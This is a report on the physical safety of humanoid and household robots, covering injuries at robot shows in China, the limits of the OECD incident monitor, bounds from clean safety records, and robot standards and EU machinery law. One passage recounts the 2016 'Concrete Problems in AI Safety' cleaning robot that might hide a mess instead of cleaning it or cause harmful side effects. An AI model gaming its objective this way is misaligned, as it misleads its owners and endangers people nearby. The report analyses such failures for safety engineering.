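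Even the worldwide total is uncertain. eWeek's *1X Opens US Factory, Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in First Year* reports that roughly 13,000 humanoids shipped in 2025, most of them Chinese. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that about 20,000 were installed that year, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Zhou thinks only a few thousand do any work and customers bought most of the others for entertainment. If he is right, most of the public's contact with humanoids so far has been at shows.

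Weight matters even when a robot moves slowly. At a walking pace of 1 metre a second, a 30-kilogram robot has 15 joules of kinetic energy. If it topples over and its centre of mass drops 0.7 metres, it releases

30 × 9.8 × 0.7 ≈ 206 joules

The energy of the robot's fall is more than twice the lower estimate for the moving revolving door in Tokyo. A soft cover would spread the force of the impact, but walking more slowly would hardly reduce the energy, because nearly all of it comes from the robot's height.

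### Injuries at shows and in tests

The OECD runs an online monitor that collects news stories about harm from AI. It has entries for four of the five injuries below. News reports describe the fifth, in Urumqi.

| Place and date | Person hurt | Reported harm | What the robot was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiangyang, November 2025 | Girl aged five | Four teeth lost, three stitches | Kicking, under an operator's control |
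| Test in China, reported December 2025 | Engineer | Pain from a kick | Copying a person's movements |
| Chengdu, February 2026 | Elderly spectator | Bruising | Leaving its planned path during a show |
| Shaanxi, reported March 2026 | Child | Blow to the face | Dancing in a shopping mall |
| Urumqi, June 2026 | Boy | Kick to the stomach | Performing martial arts |

The Xiangyang case is reported in the most detail. A kindergarten class was visiting the city's science museum on 12 November 2025 when a humanoid robot raised its leg and kicked a girl in the face. According to 羊城晚报's *湖北一5岁女童看表演被机器人踢掉4颗门牙* (2026), the kick knocked out one tooth and loosened another, and two more fell out during treatment. The museum said the operator, who worked for an exhibition company, had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. It also said the event was a rehearsal, not a scheduled show.

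The robot came from Unitree, a Chinese company whose robots often perform in public. 凤凰网's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), a report by China Newsweek, adds that the museum had no barrier, warning line or attendant around the robot. The family repeatedly asked for the operator's qualifications and training records, but nobody has produced them.

The same report covers incidents at two shows that had no physical barrier. In Chengdu, a robot about 1.6 metres tall suddenly left its preset path, moved towards the crowd and knocked down an elderly person in the front row. In Urumqi, a robot's spinning kick hit a boy in the stomach while many children watched from close by.

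Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, describes what appears to be the Urumqi case and identifies the robot as a Unitree G1, which weighs about 70 pounds (32 kg). The boy was not seriously hurt. The G1's joints can produce more than 100 newton-metres of torque. If the foot is 60 cm from the hip, 100 newton-metres produces a steady push of about 170 newtons, well above the 100-newton limit in the power-window tests. A swinging leg can briefly hit much harder.

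OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* reports that a dancing robot's arm struck a child in the face at a mall in Shaanxi. The robot did not detect the child and continued its routine. The summary doesn't name the mall or the robot's maker, or describe how badly the child was hurt.

### Fixed routines and the class of failure

A robot can dance by replaying stored movements and correcting its balance, without any sensor for detecting people. If the Shaanxi robot worked this way, its failure to detect the child was not a sensing fault. The show was safe only if everyone stayed out of reach of the robot's arms, which is an assumption about behaviour. If the robot had a system for detecting people and that system missed a small child, the accident should be classed as a perception failure. If a sensor had broken, the accident was a malfunction.

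Each explanation calls for a different remedy. A barrier would protect people in all three cases, but better detection software would not help if the robot has no detection. The OECD's summary attributes the injury to "AI malfunction", but the only fact it gives about the robot is that it continued its routine, which fits a specification failure at least as well.

China Newsweek's interview with a pseudonymous amusement-park manager suggests that many robot shows rely entirely on keeping people away from the machines. The robots are remote-controlled, and a beginner can easily learn to operate one. The usual precautions are a stage or a line of tape, with an employee watching. The manager's park clears the area before any large movement and assigns an operator and a safety officer to each performance, but no common standard requires this.

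This is useful evidence about the trade, but it does not show what the designers of any of these robots assumed. The Xiangyang, Urumqi and Shaanxi cases therefore stay unclassified under the coding rule, although behaviour is the most likely class for the first two. A manual that gave a minimum distance from spectators, or a file showing that the kick ran without checking for people, would be enough to classify them.

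In the subheading of Prada's article, engineers describe the Urumqi robot as functioning "as intended". That would rule out a malfunction, but Prada names no engineer and gives no source for the phrase, so it is weak evidence.

It may also be unclear who the designer was. 凤凰网 reports that museums often choose Unitree's robots, which other companies then adapt for exhibitions. Unitree could reasonably expect the exhibition company to keep the public at a distance, while the exhibition company could expect a robot sold for public shows not to kick a child standing in front of it. When one company builds the machine and another writes its routine, both may fail to check an assumption that safety depends on. Similarly, at Mori Tower, somebody changed the ceiling sensor's setting after the maker had designed the door.

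The robot in the engineer's case, a Unitree G1, was controlled differently. It was copying a person's movements in real time, and one of the copied kicks hit the engineer. A robot that kicks when the person it is copying kicks has done what its designers wanted. The accident could still have had a technical cause, and OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* gives two. Its note on one news story attributes the accident to a delay that made the movement late, and its note on another attributes it to an error in measuring distance. A delay of a fraction of a second is normal in such systems, so it needn't mean that anything broke. The second explanation would require the robot to have been measuring its distance from the engineer, and the entry gives no evidence that it was.

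Of these incidents, the one in Chengdu is the most likely to have been a malfunction, because the robot left the path its operators had planned. But it could also have slipped on a smooth floor, or an operator could have steered it wrongly, so the cause remains undetermined.

### The limits of the OECD's monitor

The monitor helps find cases, but software writes its summaries and the reasons for its labels. The OECD marks these texts as AI-generated and warns that they do not represent its official views. Several of them contain errors that would affect a count of cases.

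The OECD monitor's entry for Xiangyang, *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China*, is dated August 2026, when the story became national news, nine months after the kick. Plotting the entries by date would therefore place the accident in summer 2026 instead of autumn 2025. The entry also mentions a settlement with the family. On 24 August, 羊城晚报 was still reporting a dispute, in which the family wanted 150,000 yuan and the company had offered 20,000 on top of medical costs. The operator later confirmed a settlement but would not disclose the terms, according to 三立新聞網's *5歲女童遭機器人「爆頭迴旋踢」！噴血慘斷4顆牙* (2026).

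One entry can also contain more than one event. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* combines the Chengdu injury with an XPeng robot's fall on a stage in Shenzhen. The summary records no injury from the fall. A count of entries would treat the two events as one accident, and a count of robots involved in injuries might wrongly include the XPeng robot.

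The labels are inconsistent too. The monitor distinguishes incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could. The entry on the engineer lists 21 news stories from four days in December 2025. Four are about other subjects, such as technology trends for 2026. Of the 17 about the kick, the software labelled 16 as incidents and one as a hazard, because that story did not report an injury. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* covers a Unitree H1 that thrashed while hanging from a crane in a laboratory. The robot injured nobody, but the entry still counts as an incident, partly because the robot nearly hit the technicians.

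How stories reach the monitor matters more than these errors. The engineer's injury was minor, but 17 stories covered it, partly because someone had filmed it and Elon Musk commented on the video. A worse injury with no video might get no coverage. Dozens of people with phones watch robots at public shows, while the only witness to an accident in a kitchen may be the person the robot hurts.

None of the five injuries in the table happened in a private home, but hardly any customers had a humanoid at home at the time, so this doesn't show that homes are safer. The shows provide evidence that children come close to a moving robot when nothing stops them, and a home will have no stage or tape to keep them back.

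The cases can't yield an injury rate for shows either. Even if the monitor had found every injury, calculating a rate would require knowing how many hours these robots perform, which nobody has published, and estimates of how many robots exist differ by half. China's robot rental market may have grown tenfold between 2025 and 2026, according to forecasts in 凤凰网's report, so a rise in injuries could be due to more shows rather than more dangerous ones.

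### The lawsuit against Figure

In November 2025, a former safety engineer sued Figure. He claims the company fired him after he warned that its robots could hit hard enough to fracture a human skull, according to OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks*. CNBC reported that his complaint also describes a malfunctioning robot that cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance and called his allegations falsehoods.

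These are one side's claims, and filing a lawsuit doesn't prove them. Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026), a December profile of Adcock, still lists the safety lawsuit among the things to know about him. The OECD's monitor labelled the lawsuit an incident, although according to the same entry the harm had not yet occurred. Counting the monitor's incidents as injuries would therefore include one that had not happened.

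If the claim about force is true, it shows how much harm a blow could do but not how likely one is. A robot strong enough to lift a full laundry basket may be able to hurt somebody badly, so safety depends on what prevents its arm from swinging fast near a person's head. According to Koetsier, Figure 03's fingertip sensors respond to forces as light as 3 grams. They should help it handle a wine glass, but they would not detect its elbow hitting a child.

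In Hatamura's terms, arms too light and weak to fracture a skull would have native safety, while strong arms limited by software would have artificial safety. Measuring impacts across the robot's full range of speeds would largely confirm or refute the engineer's claim about force. The lawsuit could make such measurements public if Figure has them, though companies often ask courts to seal technical documents, and many cases settle before trial.

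Even if the account is accurate, the refrigerator incident would be weaker evidence of a specification failure, because the complaint attributes the gash to a malfunction. It would still be evidence of how much force a robot can exert when its controls fail.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a maker announces that its household robots have never seriously injured anyone. How much this proves depends on the number of hours the robots have worked. If serious injuries happen independently at an average rate of λ per robot-hour, the probability of having none in N hours is

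e^(−λN)

The usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

λ = ln(20) / N ≈ 3 / N

After N hours without a serious injury, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/N per hour. The table applies this to three hypothetical fleets whose robots each work four hours a day, which is how long a NEO runs on one charge. The size of the first fleet is a guess at the size of a trial in employees' homes, and the size of the last is the number of robots 1X says it can build in a year.

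| Fleet with no serious injuries | Robot-hours | Upper bound per million hours | Upper bound per robot per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 robots for six months | 146,000 | 20.5 | 1 in 33 |
| 1,000 robots for a year | 1.46 million | 2.1 | 1 in 333 |
| 10,000 robots for a year | 14.6 million | 0.21 | 1 in 3,333 |

If 1,000 robots cause no serious injuries in a year, the true rate could still be one serious injury a year for every 333 robots. At that rate, 100,000 robots would seriously injure about 300 people a year. 1X hopes to be building more than 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027.

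The bound is the highest rate reasonably compatible with the record, not an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower. It therefore doesn't show that the robots are dangerous either.

Power windows are a useful comparison because most people regard them as safe. Americans had about 250 million vehicles in 2009, so NHTSA's estimate of six deaths and 12 critical injuries a year is about one a year for every 14 million vehicles. To show with 95% confidence that household robots cause deaths and critical injuries no more often than this, a fleet would need about 42 million robot-years without one, which would take 10,000 robots 4,200 years. For rare and very serious harms, then, a clean record can't replace tests and a safe design until the robots are extremely common, and by then a dangerous design would already be in millions of homes.

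The formula is also generous to the maker, because it assumes that every serious injury becomes known. If only a fraction *r* does, the bound rises to

3 / (r × N)

If the maker learns of only one in three serious injuries, the bound triples. The maker of a robot that is always online should learn of a larger share, but Tesla's online cars did not report every Autopilot crash.

The hours also have to come from conditions similar to the ones people care about. Employees of a robot company know what their machine does badly and are probably quicker to stop it than a customer's grandparent. If few of them have toddlers, thousands of hours in their homes provide little evidence about the risk to toddlers. Hours with a remote operator should be counted separately, just as highway and city miles should be when comparing driver-assist systems.

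If a software update changes how the robot moves or detects people, the hours before the update are weaker evidence about the robot after it. A maker that changed the control software every month would have about a twelfth of each year's hours on any one version, so the bound for that version would be about 12 times as high. Counting each version separately is the strictest method, since most updates do not change most of the robot's behaviour, but somebody has to establish that for each update.

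A maker can learn more quickly by counting milder events. If robots bump into people harmlessly 1,000 times for every serious injury, a fleet of 1,000 robots with one serious injury every five years would have about 200 harmless bumps a year. That is enough to compare two versions of the software, or homes with and without small children, within months. The 1,000-to-1 ratio is invented, and bumps predict serious injuries only if the two happen in similar ways. The most common accidents with Japan's revolving doors happened differently from the serious ones. A maker would therefore need to count contacts, falls and near misses, and record how each one happened.

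## Which patterns carry over to general-purpose household robots

Household robots have worked too few hours to be judged by their own accidents. But we can check whether the conditions that made older devices dangerous also hold for a robot with arms in an ordinary home. The table sorts the main cases by the assumption that proved false. The Mori Tower door appears more than once because several assumptions proved false there.

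| Assumption | Main cases | Does the pattern carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Revolving doors that knocked down people in their eighties; robot vacuums that pushed electric heaters | Yes |
| Behaviour | Children under garage doors; a knee on a window switch; a bumped seat button; drivers who stopped watching the road | In altered form |
| Perception | The ceiling sensor at Mori Tower; garage-door openers that reversed for wood but not for a mannequin; cameras blinded by glare | In altered form |
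| Response | The Mori Tower door, which took 25 cm to stop; a litter box that paused and then resumed | Yes |
| State | Rear car doors without power; door wings that folded in a typhoon; Autopilot on slippery roads | In altered form |
| Upkeep | The 135 cm sensor setting at Mori Tower; a garage-door beam mounted too high; a litter-box update that owners had to find for themselves | Mostly not |
| Objective | Cars that rolled through stop signs | In altered form |

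A household robot might carry a pan of hot soup from the stove to the table while a ten-month-old crawls across the kitchen. The robot in this example is 1.65 metres tall and weighs 30 kilograms, like 1X's NEO, and it walks at 1 metre a second. The other figures for it are plausible guesses.

### Who is in the kitchen, and what they do

The population failures came from designing for healthy adults. Robot makers can hardly overlook children. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a working draft of rules common to all robots, states that service robots can be used with people of any age or ability. But engineers still lack figures for many of these people. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft of the main standard for service robots, ISO 13482, refers designers to another standard for the speed at which people approach a machine. It adds in a footnote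 that designers should consider whether those numbers suit elderly people and children. The pain limits for contact with robots have the same gap. A designer who knows that a baby will be on the floor may still have no reliable figure for how fast the baby crawls or how hard a push it can take.

Robots can also create hazards by moving objects, and this pattern carries over with more ways to go wrong. A robot vacuum could only push a heater, but a robot with arms can put almost anything almost anywhere. It might tidy a chair into the space under an open window, where a toddler can climb it.

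The behaviour failures had two main causes: people started a movement by accident, or they failed to supervise one that depended on them. A television or an older sibling's joke might start a robot that obeys speech, even though it has no switch for a knee to press. Car seats were fixed with a button that somebody has to hold down, but that would defeat the purpose of a robot that works by itself.

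Supervision is the more serious problem. Suppose a parent in the dining room asks the robot to bring soup from the kitchen, where a ten-month-old may be crawling on the floor. The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) requires that an operator be able to check from the controls that nobody is in the danger zone, or that the machine be unable to start while somebody is. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning and allow people time to get away. The parent can't see the kitchen floor, the danger zone moves with the robot, and the baby wouldn't know to move away when the warning sounds.

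People will also adapt to the robot. A child who finds that it always stops may start stepping in front of it as a game, much as children raced under garage doors. The robot then has to stop every time, even when it is carrying something.

### A pan that hides a child

Household robots should largely avoid one kind of perception failure. The sensor at Mori Tower and the badly mounted garage-door beams missed children who were below a fixed height. A robot that interprets camera images isn't restricted to one height, but its cameras move around the house with it, and the things it carries can block their view.

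Suppose the robot's camera is 1.55 metres above the floor and the pan is at 1 metre. The pan is 24 cm across, with its near edge 36 cm in front of the camera and its far edge 60 cm in front. The crawling child's back is 35 cm high. A line of sight that grazes the pan at a horizontal distance *x* comes down to the height of the child's back at

distance = x × (1.55 − 0.35) / (1.55 − 1.00) ≈ 2.2 × x

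The pan therefore hides the child's back in a strip from about 79 to 131 cm ahead. The strip is also about 52 cm wide, enough to cover most of a baby. A second camera at hip height would remove the problem, and a robot that had detected the child a moment earlier could store roughly where the child was. Without a second camera or a stored position, better recognition of children wouldn't help, because the child doesn't appear in the camera's image.

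Steam from the soup may also fog the lens, so the robot has to detect that its view has got worse. Tesla's cars have been used far more on roads than any home robot has in kitchens, yet they often failed to detect reduced visibility in time. Perception failures therefore carry over, but the blind spots are temporary rather than permanent.

### Stopping an arm, a pan and a whole robot

The revolving door's stopping distance was v × t + v² / (2 × a), where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before braking and *a* the deceleration. The same formula applies to a household robot, but a robot carrying soup can't brake as hard without spilling it.

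When a pan slows down, the liquid climbs its leading edge. In a steady stop it rises by roughly

rise = radius of pan × a / g

where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. If the soup is 3 cm below the rim of a pan with a 12 cm radius, it reaches the rim at a deceleration of about 2.45 metres per second squared. Sudden braking makes the soup slosh roughly twice as high, so the safe limit is about 1.2.

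| What has to stop | Speed | Delay | Deceleration | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty arm | 1 m/s | 0.1 s | 5 m/s² | 20 cm |
| Arm holding the soup | 1 m/s | 0.1 s | 1.2 m/s² | 52 cm |
| Whole robot carrying the soup | 1 m/s | 0.3 s | 1.2 m/s² | 72 cm |

The delay is longer in the last row because the robot has to recognise a child on the floor, whereas an arm can react to touch. The whole robot takes 1.13 seconds to stop. A child crawling towards it at 0.4 metres a second covers another 45 cm in that time, so the robot must start reacting when the child is about 1.2 metres from its feet, which is inside the strip the pan hides. The robot holds the pan out in front, so it needs another 60 cm to keep the pan from passing over the child.

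The response pattern carries over, and the load makes it worse, because a harder stop would shorten the distance but throw hot soup forward, towards the child. As with the revolving doors, a lower speed is a better remedy than stronger brakes. At half the speed, the robot stops in 25 cm, and the distance at which it has to react falls from 120 cm to 54 cm.

None of the earlier devices had to handle dangerous objects. A window or a door hurts people with its own moving parts, so a limit on force or speed covers most of the danger. A household robot may also pick up a knife, a bottle of bleach or a pan. Soup at 70°C can burn a child's skin in about a second, so a robot that spills it could cause a serious injury while satisfying every contact-force limit. A maker could forbid the robot to carry anything hot while a child is in the room, but that rule works only if the robot knows what is hot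 and who is there.

### When switching off makes the robot fall

For most machines, the safe response to trouble is to cut the power. A two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power makes it fall. If the robot carrying the soup topples like a stiff plank, its head reaches the floor at

speed = √(3 × 9.8 × 1.65) ≈ 7 metres a second

This is about 25 km/h, seven times its walking speed. Robots on a wide wheeled base mostly avoid the problem. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, wrote in a 2025 essay that people shouldn't come within 3 metres of a full-size walking robot.

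Brooks argues that when one of these robots starts to tip, its motors put a lot of energy into the legs to recover its balance. The legs lose that energy by pushing against the ground if the recovery succeeds, but if it fails, they swing freely with the energy still in them and can hit whatever is nearby.

He adds that small robots give a misleading impression of safety. If every length grows by a factor *s*, mass grows by *s*³, so a robot twice as tall needs about eight times the energy for the same movements. In a fall the difference is larger still, because the robot's weight also drops from twice the height:

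energy of fall = mass × g × height, which grows as s³ × s = s⁴

Doubling the height therefore gives 16 times the energy. But the rule only holds if the design stays the same, and makers can change it. Unitree's G1 is 1.32 metres tall and weighs about 35 kilograms with its battery. Scaled up to NEO's height, it would weigh about 68 kilograms, more than twice NEO's weight. Brooks's 3 metres is also a rule of thumb, and he has a commercial interest in wheeled robots. But his point about falling doesn't depend on the exact distance, because even a 30-kilogram robot can injure a baby by falling on it.

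Stopping without falling requires space. In a standard simplified model, which treats the robot as a single mass on light legs, a walking robot can stop in one step only if it puts its foot ahead of its centre of mass by

distance = v × √(height of centre of mass / g) = 1 × √(0.9 / 9.8) ≈ 30 cm

If the child is lying where that foot has to go, the robot must step somewhere else and keep moving, step on the child, or fall. Slowing to half a metre a second halves the distance to 15 cm, which is another reason for the robot to walk slowly near children.

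A robot could respond to a failing battery by crouching or sitting down. This takes little energy, because gravity lowers the robot and the motors only control the descent. But the computer, sensors and motors must keep working for another second or two, so the design depends on a backup supply.

Designers must also choose whether a robot's gripper stays closed or opens when the power fails. A gripper that stays closed won't drop a pan, but it also won't release a child's wrist. Tesla's rear doors had a similar fault, since they stayed closed without power, which was the wrong position for people inside a burning car. For a gripper, the right position depends on what it is holding. State failures therefore carry over in altered form, and this is probably the most important change for two-legged robots.

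### Settings and updates

Household robots have the clearest advantage in the upkeep class. An installer or building manager could alter a door's sensor without the maker knowing. A home robot arrives assembled, and its maker can lock the safety settings, check the software version and stop an outdated robot from walking. The European regulation forbids changes to settings, by operators or by the machine itself, that could lead to hazardous situations.

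Worn joints and greasy lenses remain problems, although a connected robot can test for some of these faults. A robot that needs its maker's servers for safety fixes will stop getting them if the company fails, and some of today's robot companies probably will fail.

### What the owner asked for

The rolling stop was a bad objective that Tesla chose once for every car. A general-purpose robot gets a new objective each time somebody speaks to it, and ordinary requests leave out most of the requirements. A person asked to "bring the soup while it's hot" doesn't need to be told not to carry it over the baby, but a robot that took the request literally would have a reason to hurry and might carry it over the baby if that were faster.

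AI researchers have used a household robot to illustrate this problem for a decade. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, describes an imaginary cleaning robot that learns from rewards. It might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route, hide a mess instead of cleaning it up, or experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind built small simulated worlds to study several of the paper's problems, but later work on these problems mostly concerned software, particularly language models. The robot vacuum that pushed a heater against a sofa in Tokyo in 2018 had not been trained with rewards, but it caused much the same kind of side effect as the broken vase because it did its job without taking anything else into account.

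Newer AI models can infer far more of what people leave unsaid. In the household tests described earlier, models often identified the right precaution when somebody pointed out the hazard but missed it when nobody did. The failure has shifted from lacking basic knowledge, such as that soup can burn someone, to not applying it when it is needed.

When a control can start several different actions, the European regulation requires the machine to display clearly which one it is about to perform and, where necessary, ask for confirmation. This suits a lift truck with a row of functions, but a useful confirmation from a robot that accepts any sentence would have to include the route and the risk, such as "I'll carry the soup past the baby. Is that all right?" Owners who hear such questions twenty times a day will start saying yes without listening. Objective failures also carry over in altered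 form, and although the older record has only one clear example, they could become common in household robots.

### Controllers without a written specification

For a power window, an investigator can read the specification, find the motor-current threshold and ask whether it was low enough. Neural networks trained on examples now control the movements of many robots. In reinforcement learning, as Brooks explains, the robot learns a policy, which maps its current sensor readings to its next action. The policy is exact in that the same inputs and internal settings give the same output or the same odds. But it consists of millions or billions of numbers and contains no written rule, such as "slow down near children", for an investigator to check.

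The formula D, S ⊢ R then lacks a readable specification S. Engineers must rely instead on the training data, the objective that training rewarded, and test results. From these they can estimate whether the requirements R will be met, but they can't prove it, and the estimate holds only if homes resemble the data. That resemblance becomes the most important assumption about the environment in D.

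Suppose a network makes a dangerous move in one in ten scenes with a crawling child and a hot pan, and never in any other scene. If such scenes make up one in 10,000 of the test set, the network fails once in 100,000 tests and looks excellent. In a home with a baby, they may make up one in 50 of the scenes in which the robot is cooking. The same network would then fail in one in 500 cooking scenes, only because the mix of scenes is different.

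Investigators would also need to adapt the coding rule. Its first step is to establish whether the device departed from its design, but the only complete record of a learned controller's design is the network that the maker released. A malfunction would then mean that a part broke or that the robot was not running the released network. Any other harmful movement would be a candidate specification failure. The evidence from before the harm could be an inventory of the training data that lists no crawling children, or a test set in which the robot's hands were always empty.

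Such inventories may become easier to obtain. ISO is drafting a standard for the quality, security and privacy of the datasets that makers use to train and test humanoid robots. The draft reached the committee stage on 30 June 2026. If the final version requires makers to record who and what appears in the data, those records will give investigators something close to a specification.

A robot whose behaviour changes as it learns after the sale also poses a legal problem. A product-liability lawyer, writing on Mondaq, asks what a court should treat as the "design" of such a robot. The question is easier if the maker trains the network centrally and releases it in numbered versions, because each version is fixed and a court can have it tested. If robots instead kept learning separately in each home, every robot would have a different design.

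Makers can also put a conventional controller around the learned one. It might cap the robot's speed whenever a person is within 2 metres, whatever speed the network outputs. Engineers can write that rule down, inspect it and test it. Its weakness is that the robot probably uses another trained network to detect whether a person is that close.

### The case that household robots will be different

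The best argument against relying on the older record is that most of those devices could sense very little. A door with a few infrared beams couldn't tell a child from a suitcase, whereas current AI models can recognise a baby, a cat or a candle without special training. That ability would probably have prevented some of the deaths in the record.

But a robot often encounters the people it lives with. A robot that passes a child 20 times a day does so 7,300 times a year. If it overlooked the child once in 10,000 encounters, there would be about 0.7 misses a year in each home, or 7,300 a year across 10,000 homes. Most of these misses would be harmless because the robot would be moving slowly, carrying nothing or going the other way. Safety then depends on those conditions, as it did for doors.

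*Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Erikk Cass of iMerit thinks humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in the systems they need to learn from every failure. iMerit sells data services to AI developers, so it benefits if robot makers believe this. Cass also argues, more convincingly, that a robot that has to swerve away from somebody at the last moment made a mistake earlier, when it chose its route. In the soup example, the robot should wait until the child has left the kitchen.

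Makers also point to light, padded bodies. This is the strongest of the claims because it doesn't depend on the robot detecting anything, which is what Hatamura meant by native safety. Low weight reduces the energy of every blow, and padding spreads it out. Padding has limits in a fall, however. If the robot's falling energy, about 206 joules, all went into one contact and the padding compressed by 5 cm, the average force would be

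206 / 0.05 ≈ 4,100 newtons

That is about two-thirds of the force the Door Project measured on the head of its dummy. A real fall would usually spread the energy over several points of contact. Padding also doesn't reduce the danger from the soup. A light, weak machine can still kill if it keeps squeezing, as the litter boxes that trapped cats show.

Fast software updates give household robots another advantage over garage-door openers, which stayed in use for decades. Car recalls partly support this claim. Hyundai began updating its seats within days of deciding on a recall, but it decided only after months of claims and a death. Updates shorten the time between understanding a hazard and fixing it, but they don't help anyone notice it, and a bad update can give every robot the same new fault overnight.

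The last claim is that remote staff can step in. The lawyer's article on Mondaq puts NEO's autonomy at 60 to 70%, with a person in a virtual-reality headset doing the rest. A remote operator could see that the kitchen is a bad place for hot soup and choose to wait, which current AI models may not do. An operator can't rescue a situation that is already going wrong. If a person takes 1.5 seconds to react and the video link adds 0.2 seconds, the stopping distance becomes

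1 × 1.7 + 1² / (2 × 1.2) ≈ 2.1 metres

which is longer than the free floor in many kitchens. If the operator's job is only to watch until something happens, the Autopilot crashes suggest that the operator will often be looking elsewhere. Remote staff are therefore useful for doing difficult tasks and much less useful as a safety system.

These differences should make some old accidents rarer, particularly those caused by a crude sensor or a setting someone changed. They do much less to prevent harm from falls, hot or sharp loads, and requests that omit something important, none of which the older devices had to deal with.

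### What the robot standards cover

ISO 13482 dates from 2014, before anyone sold a humanoid for the home. ISO put a revised draft to a vote between August and November 2024 and had registered a final draft for approval by June 2026. The testing company Intertek advertises a webinar on the 2026 edition in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, so the new edition is either out or close to publication.

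The 2024 draft fits household robots fairly well. It covers mobile robots for personal use, and it applies to a robot with many uses if any of them is within its scope. It has separate clauses on power failure, on instability while travelling, carrying loads or colliding, and on autonomous decisions. An annex gives an example of how to evaluate braking distance. Each clause puts safe design first, then protective measures, then information for users. That order is right, because warnings achieved little with garage doors.

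The draft mainly covers human safety, so a robot that injures a cat could still conform to it. It also defines "allowed contact" as any contact the manufacturer permits, so the manufacturer decides how much touching is normal. A manufacturer that permits adults to lean on the robot has to consider whether a toddler will do the same.

ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is a separate draft standard for robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. By June 2026 it had reached the committee-draft stage, several stages before publication. It will not apply to a household robot carrying soup, because it covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public and leaves out hazards from dangerous loads, such as molten metal and acids.

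Engineers are therefore writing the most detailed rules on robot falls for places where everyone nearby is a trained adult. This order makes sense, because factories are buying humanoids first and can fence them off. The risk is that makers will later reuse these rules in homes, even though they were written for places with only trained adults nearby. *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather's slides for the standards body ASTM, lists both dynamic stability and untrained users among the risks that existing standards overlook.

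Academic research won't necessarily fill the gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most concerned physical safety. Fewer dealt with standards, which lagged behind the technology.

### The European machinery law from January 2027

The European Union's machinery regulation applies from 20 January 2027, but it may not cover household robots. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment, and gives a washing machine with Wi-Fi as an example. A robot that does the laundry might also count as an appliance, although it has much more in common with an industrial robot. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has an annex linking its clauses to the regulation, so its drafters evidently expected the regulation to cover at least some service robots.

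If the regulation does apply, several of its requirements address the soup problem directly. A power cut or a lost network connection must not create a hazard, and nothing the machine is holding may fall. An emergency stop must stop the machine as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. The regulation normally requires a machine to cut the power to its motors once it has stopped, but it allows the power to stay on if the machine monitors and maintains the stop. A two-legged robot would have to rely on that exception whenever it stood still.

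Other requirements are a poor fit for household robots. A machine with "self-evolving" behaviour must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". A factory robot arm's task might be welding within a marked area, but a household robot's task is whatever somebody asks for, and its space is the whole home. A maker could define both so broadly that the rule excluded nothing, or narrowly enough for the rule to be useful, for example by ruling out handling hot liquids near children.

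It is also unclear which networks count as self-evolving. If a self-evolving system performs a safety function, an independent body has to assess it before sale. The regulation exempts software that can't learn or evolve and only carries out programmed functions. A network that the maker trained and then froze no longer learns, but nobody programmed its behaviour line by line. Intertek (2025) argues that such networks should usually be treated as self-evolving because they evolved during training. That reading would bring more work to testing companies such as Intertek, but it is also safer, since freezing a network doesn't make it easier to inspect.

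The regulation would give investigators better evidence after an accident. Machines must keep a log of safety-software versions for five years, and self-evolving systems must keep data on their safety-related decisions for one year. Investigators could then establish which version was running, which is difficult to do for the Palisade's seats. But makers have to provide these records only to national authorities that give reasons for asking, so families and researchers may learn no more than they do about Tesla's crashes.

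One recital in the regulation's explanatory introduction already looks wrong. It allows companies to display machines that don't comply at trade fairs and demonstrations, on the ground that this "would not present any safety risk". That is true of a robot standing still, but moving robots have kicked or struck children who were watching them at shows in China.

Under the EU's AI Act, a safety system that uses AI could have had to satisfy both that law and the machinery regulation. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moves the technical requirements for AI in machines into the machinery regulation, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them. The consumer organisation BEUC objected that the change creates "dangerous loopholes", as IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*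 reports. In EUROGIP's view, the duties have moved rather than disappeared, and their effect depends on what the Commission writes. The general safety requirements still apply in the meantime, but the first household robots could be on sale in Europe for a year and a half before the detailed requirements for AI exist.

The United States has no comparable law, and the lawyer writing on Mondaq finds no coherent framework there for such robots. Makers can test their robots against UL 3300, a North American safety standard for service robots. The CPSC can act on a dangerous product after it goes on sale, and usually does so after somebody has complained or been hurt.
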